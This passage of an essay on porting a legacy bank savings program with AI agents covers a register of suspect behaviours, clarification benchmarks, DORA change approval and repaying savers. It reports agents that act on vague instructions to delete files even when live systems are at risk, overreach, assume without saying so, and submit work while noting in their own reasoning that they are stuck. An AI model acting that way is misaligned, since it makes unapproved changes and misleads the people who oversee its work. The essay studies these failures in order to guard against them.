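Who should answer depends on the evidence. If nothing outside the code mentions fractions of a penny, the manager responsible for savings accounts can choose a policy. If the bank published a leaflet promising 8p, a lawyer has to decide whether that promise was binding. The agent should describe the behaviour, the evidence on both sides, the money involved and the choices, so that the person can answer without reading COBOL.

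### A register of suspect behaviours

Feathers recommends a similar practice for tests of old code. In the passage that alvarogarcia7 quotes, he advises programmers to keep a test that records unexpected behaviour, mark it as suspicious, and find out what a fix would affect. Ferenczi and colleagues call such behaviour "broken-as-usual" when it departs from the product's original definition but has become part of the product. They want tests of a port to cover it.

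For a whole system, the bank can collect these cases in a register. The entry for the savings program might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Cuts daily interest to whole pence, so £1,400 at 2% earns 7p |
| Location | The interest calculation and the definition of `DAILY-INTEREST` |
| Evidence of a rule | The line lacks `ROUNDED` |
| Evidence of a mistake | A launch leaflet shows 8p |
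| What depends on it | The ledger and tax certificates |
| Harm if it is a mistake | About £5,000 a day, to savers |
| Who decides, and by when | The head of savings, after legal advice, by 31 March |
| Test | Fails if the payment on £1,400 changes |

The port reproduces the behaviour, and the bank corrects it later as a separate change with its own approval. This makes the port much easier to check. Suppose the port rounds and also contains a fault that affects 1,000 of the million accounts. A comparison with the old program would show about 500,000 differences, with the 1,000 faults hidden among them. If the port drops fractions of a penny, as the old program does, only the 1,000 appear. Once the bank has fixed those faults and switched to rounding, it can predict which payments should rise by a penny and treat any other difference as a fault.

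Correcting the old program first, as GitHub did, also keeps the old and new programs comparable, but it requires people who can still change the old one safely.

An error left to be corrected later often never gets corrected, because the project team moves on once the port works and the correction has to compete with new features for funding. Listing the error in a register can even make it easier to neglect, because it then seems to be under control.

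Guessing immediately may still be much worse. If the error in the first example does £100,000 of harm a year, the bank would have to keep the behaviour for about 47 years before the expected cost matched that of changing it without asking. The bank can also make delay harder. It can give each entry a deadline and a running total of the harm, report overdue entries to its board, and reserve money for corrections before the port begins. These measures don't force managers to act. Phoenix's executives launched the system without functions that were on their own list. Some entries can reasonably stay open permanently if the behaviour is lawful and does little harm.

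### Do agents ask when they should?

All of this depends on agents noticing when they are guessing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used a model to rewrite 500 real bug reports as vague summaries. Agents had to fix each bug from its summary, and in one version of the experiment they could question a simulated user who had the full report. Asking raised the share of bugs they fixed by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the success rate it had with full reports.

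In that trial the instructions made asking compulsory. The researchers then gave agents either a full report or a summary, with varying encouragement to ask:

| Model | Encouragement to ask | Asked about a full report | Did not ask about a vague one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Strong | 0% | 100% |

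These models are now old, but the table shows why an owner should measure needless and missed questions separately. Llama missed very few vague reports because it asked about nearly everything. When the models had to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 got almost as much information from four questions per task as Qwen did from six, because it read the code first and asked only about what it could not find there.

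*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) made the gaps harder to spot. It put 1,131 missing values, ambiguous requests and contradictions into 300 programming and database tasks. A simulated colleague answered a question only if it addressed a real gap. With complete information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to work out what to ask, it solved 39.3%. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

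Many gaps became visible only during the work. Opus found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. An owner should therefore expect questions throughout a port and keep somebody available to answer them.

Newer models are much better at this. On the December 2026 leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Opus 4.6. The score appears to count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so it probably overstates the success rate for an owner who will use only one port.

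Asking does not guarantee that the agent understands the answer. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks based on paid jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Agents questioned a simulated client, then wrote the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna met all the requirements in 6% of tasks without asking, 49% after asking, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. The highest score after asking was GPT-6 Astra's 67%. The agents had instructions to clarify important details, so the results do not show how often they would have asked unprompted.

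The researchers also tested what each agent had learned from the conversation. The client had fully explained some of the initially hidden requirements, but agents still gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of these, depending on the model. The bank could use a similar check. If a manager decides that the savings program should round, the agent should state what the program will then pay on several balances before changing any code.

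Agents left to themselves often make assumptions without mentioning them. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found this in programming problems with important details removed. On the same problems, *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, at a low reasoning setting, asked only 15% of the necessary questions. About 41% of the questions it did ask were unnecessary or repeated.

Their method has the model propose many questions, each with two plausible answers. It discards any that the instructions already answer, then writes three programs for each remaining answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps a question only if the two groups of programs reliably give different results. This raised the share of necessary questions that GPT-5.5 asked to 37%, but half of the questions it asked were still unnecessary. For the savings program, the method would keep "cut or round?" if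 it tried a balance of £1,400, for which the two answers give 7p and 8p. If it tried only £1,460, both answers would give 8p and it would discard the question.

An agent should also be more cautious when a mistake could do more damage, but some agents are not. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on vague instructions for operating software systems, such as deleting old files. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would do limited damage, and in 64.0% when it could affect shared or live systems. When they acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the agent and model. The trials used small models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may be more careful. The software running the model also mattered, as one model asked a question in 31.8% of runs with one agent program and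 10.5% with another.

The bank should have a separate program compare the costs and block unapproved changes to important behaviours until tests show that its agent responds to the size of the possible harm. Asking questions may do more to clarify a goal than to prevent broken constraints. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers to an agent's questions about an unclear goal would raise its success rate by about 15 percentage points, but would do little to prevent violations of constraints.

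In real use, agents seldom ask. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of its turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work on half of their prompts. However, Anthropic's own figures, summarised by CFA UK, show that on the most complex tasks Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it. The two results may differ partly because most turns in ordinary use are short and simple.

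In the experiments with simulated users, somebody knew the answer to the agent's question. With a legacy system, there may be nobody who knows what was originally intended, and the owner then has to decide what the system should do in future.

### Who may decide

Engineers can decide whether the port matches the old program and repair any accidental difference without asking anyone. The business owner, meaning the manager responsible for the product or service, chooses between lawful policies. Legal staff advise on whether a behaviour breaks a law or contract, and a court makes the final decision if people dispute it. A regulator can investigate, impose fines and, within its powers, require changes, but it does not usually choose a bank's rounding rule.

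The business owner may have a conflict of interest. For example, a savings manager whose results improve when the bank pays less interest should not be the only judge of whether 7p is a mistake. A specialist can explain what the program does, but that knowledge does not give them authority over customers' money. The agent does not have that authority either, however good its evidence.

### What the rules on records require

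The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how banks and other financial firms manage technology risks. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out the detailed requirements. Article 17 requires a firm's procedures for changing software to keep the people who approve a change independent of those who request it or carry it out. The procedures must also define responsibilities, ensure that each change is specified and planned, and check that security requirements are met. Article 38 requires smaller firms under a simplified regime to have a procedure for recording every change.

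A correction that an agent makes silently during a port would fit badly with these rules, because nobody has specified or approved it as a change. A second copy of the same agent would be a poor independent approver. The register can supply much of the necessary record if the bank adds who approved the correction, when it took effect and what the tests showed. The register should also include decisions to keep a behaviour, so that the next team need not investigate it again.

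These rules protect the reliability of systems more than the fairness of their calculations, so a bank could document every change perfectly and still underpay its savers.

### Repaying people harmed by an old error

Correcting the program prevents further losses but does not repay past ones. Compensation usually aims to put people where they would have been without the error, though what they are owed depends on the law and any time limits. For the saver with £1,400, a missing penny a day comes to about £36.50 over ten years, plus the interest the money would have earned. A larger error may also have caused other losses, such as charges for a missed payment.

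The bank should look for the affected customers itself, because few of them could have noticed the error. It can run the old program and a corrected copy on past records and add up the differences for each account. This requires old balances, interest rates and records of closed accounts, so the bank should keep them when the port goes live. It also needs a way to reach former customers and the heirs of those who have died.

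Some errors will have caused the bank to pay customers too much. The bank should not let an agent start recovering that money automatically, since the customers may have spent it in good faith and the law may protect them. A person should review the evidence and hear any objection before the bank takes anything back.
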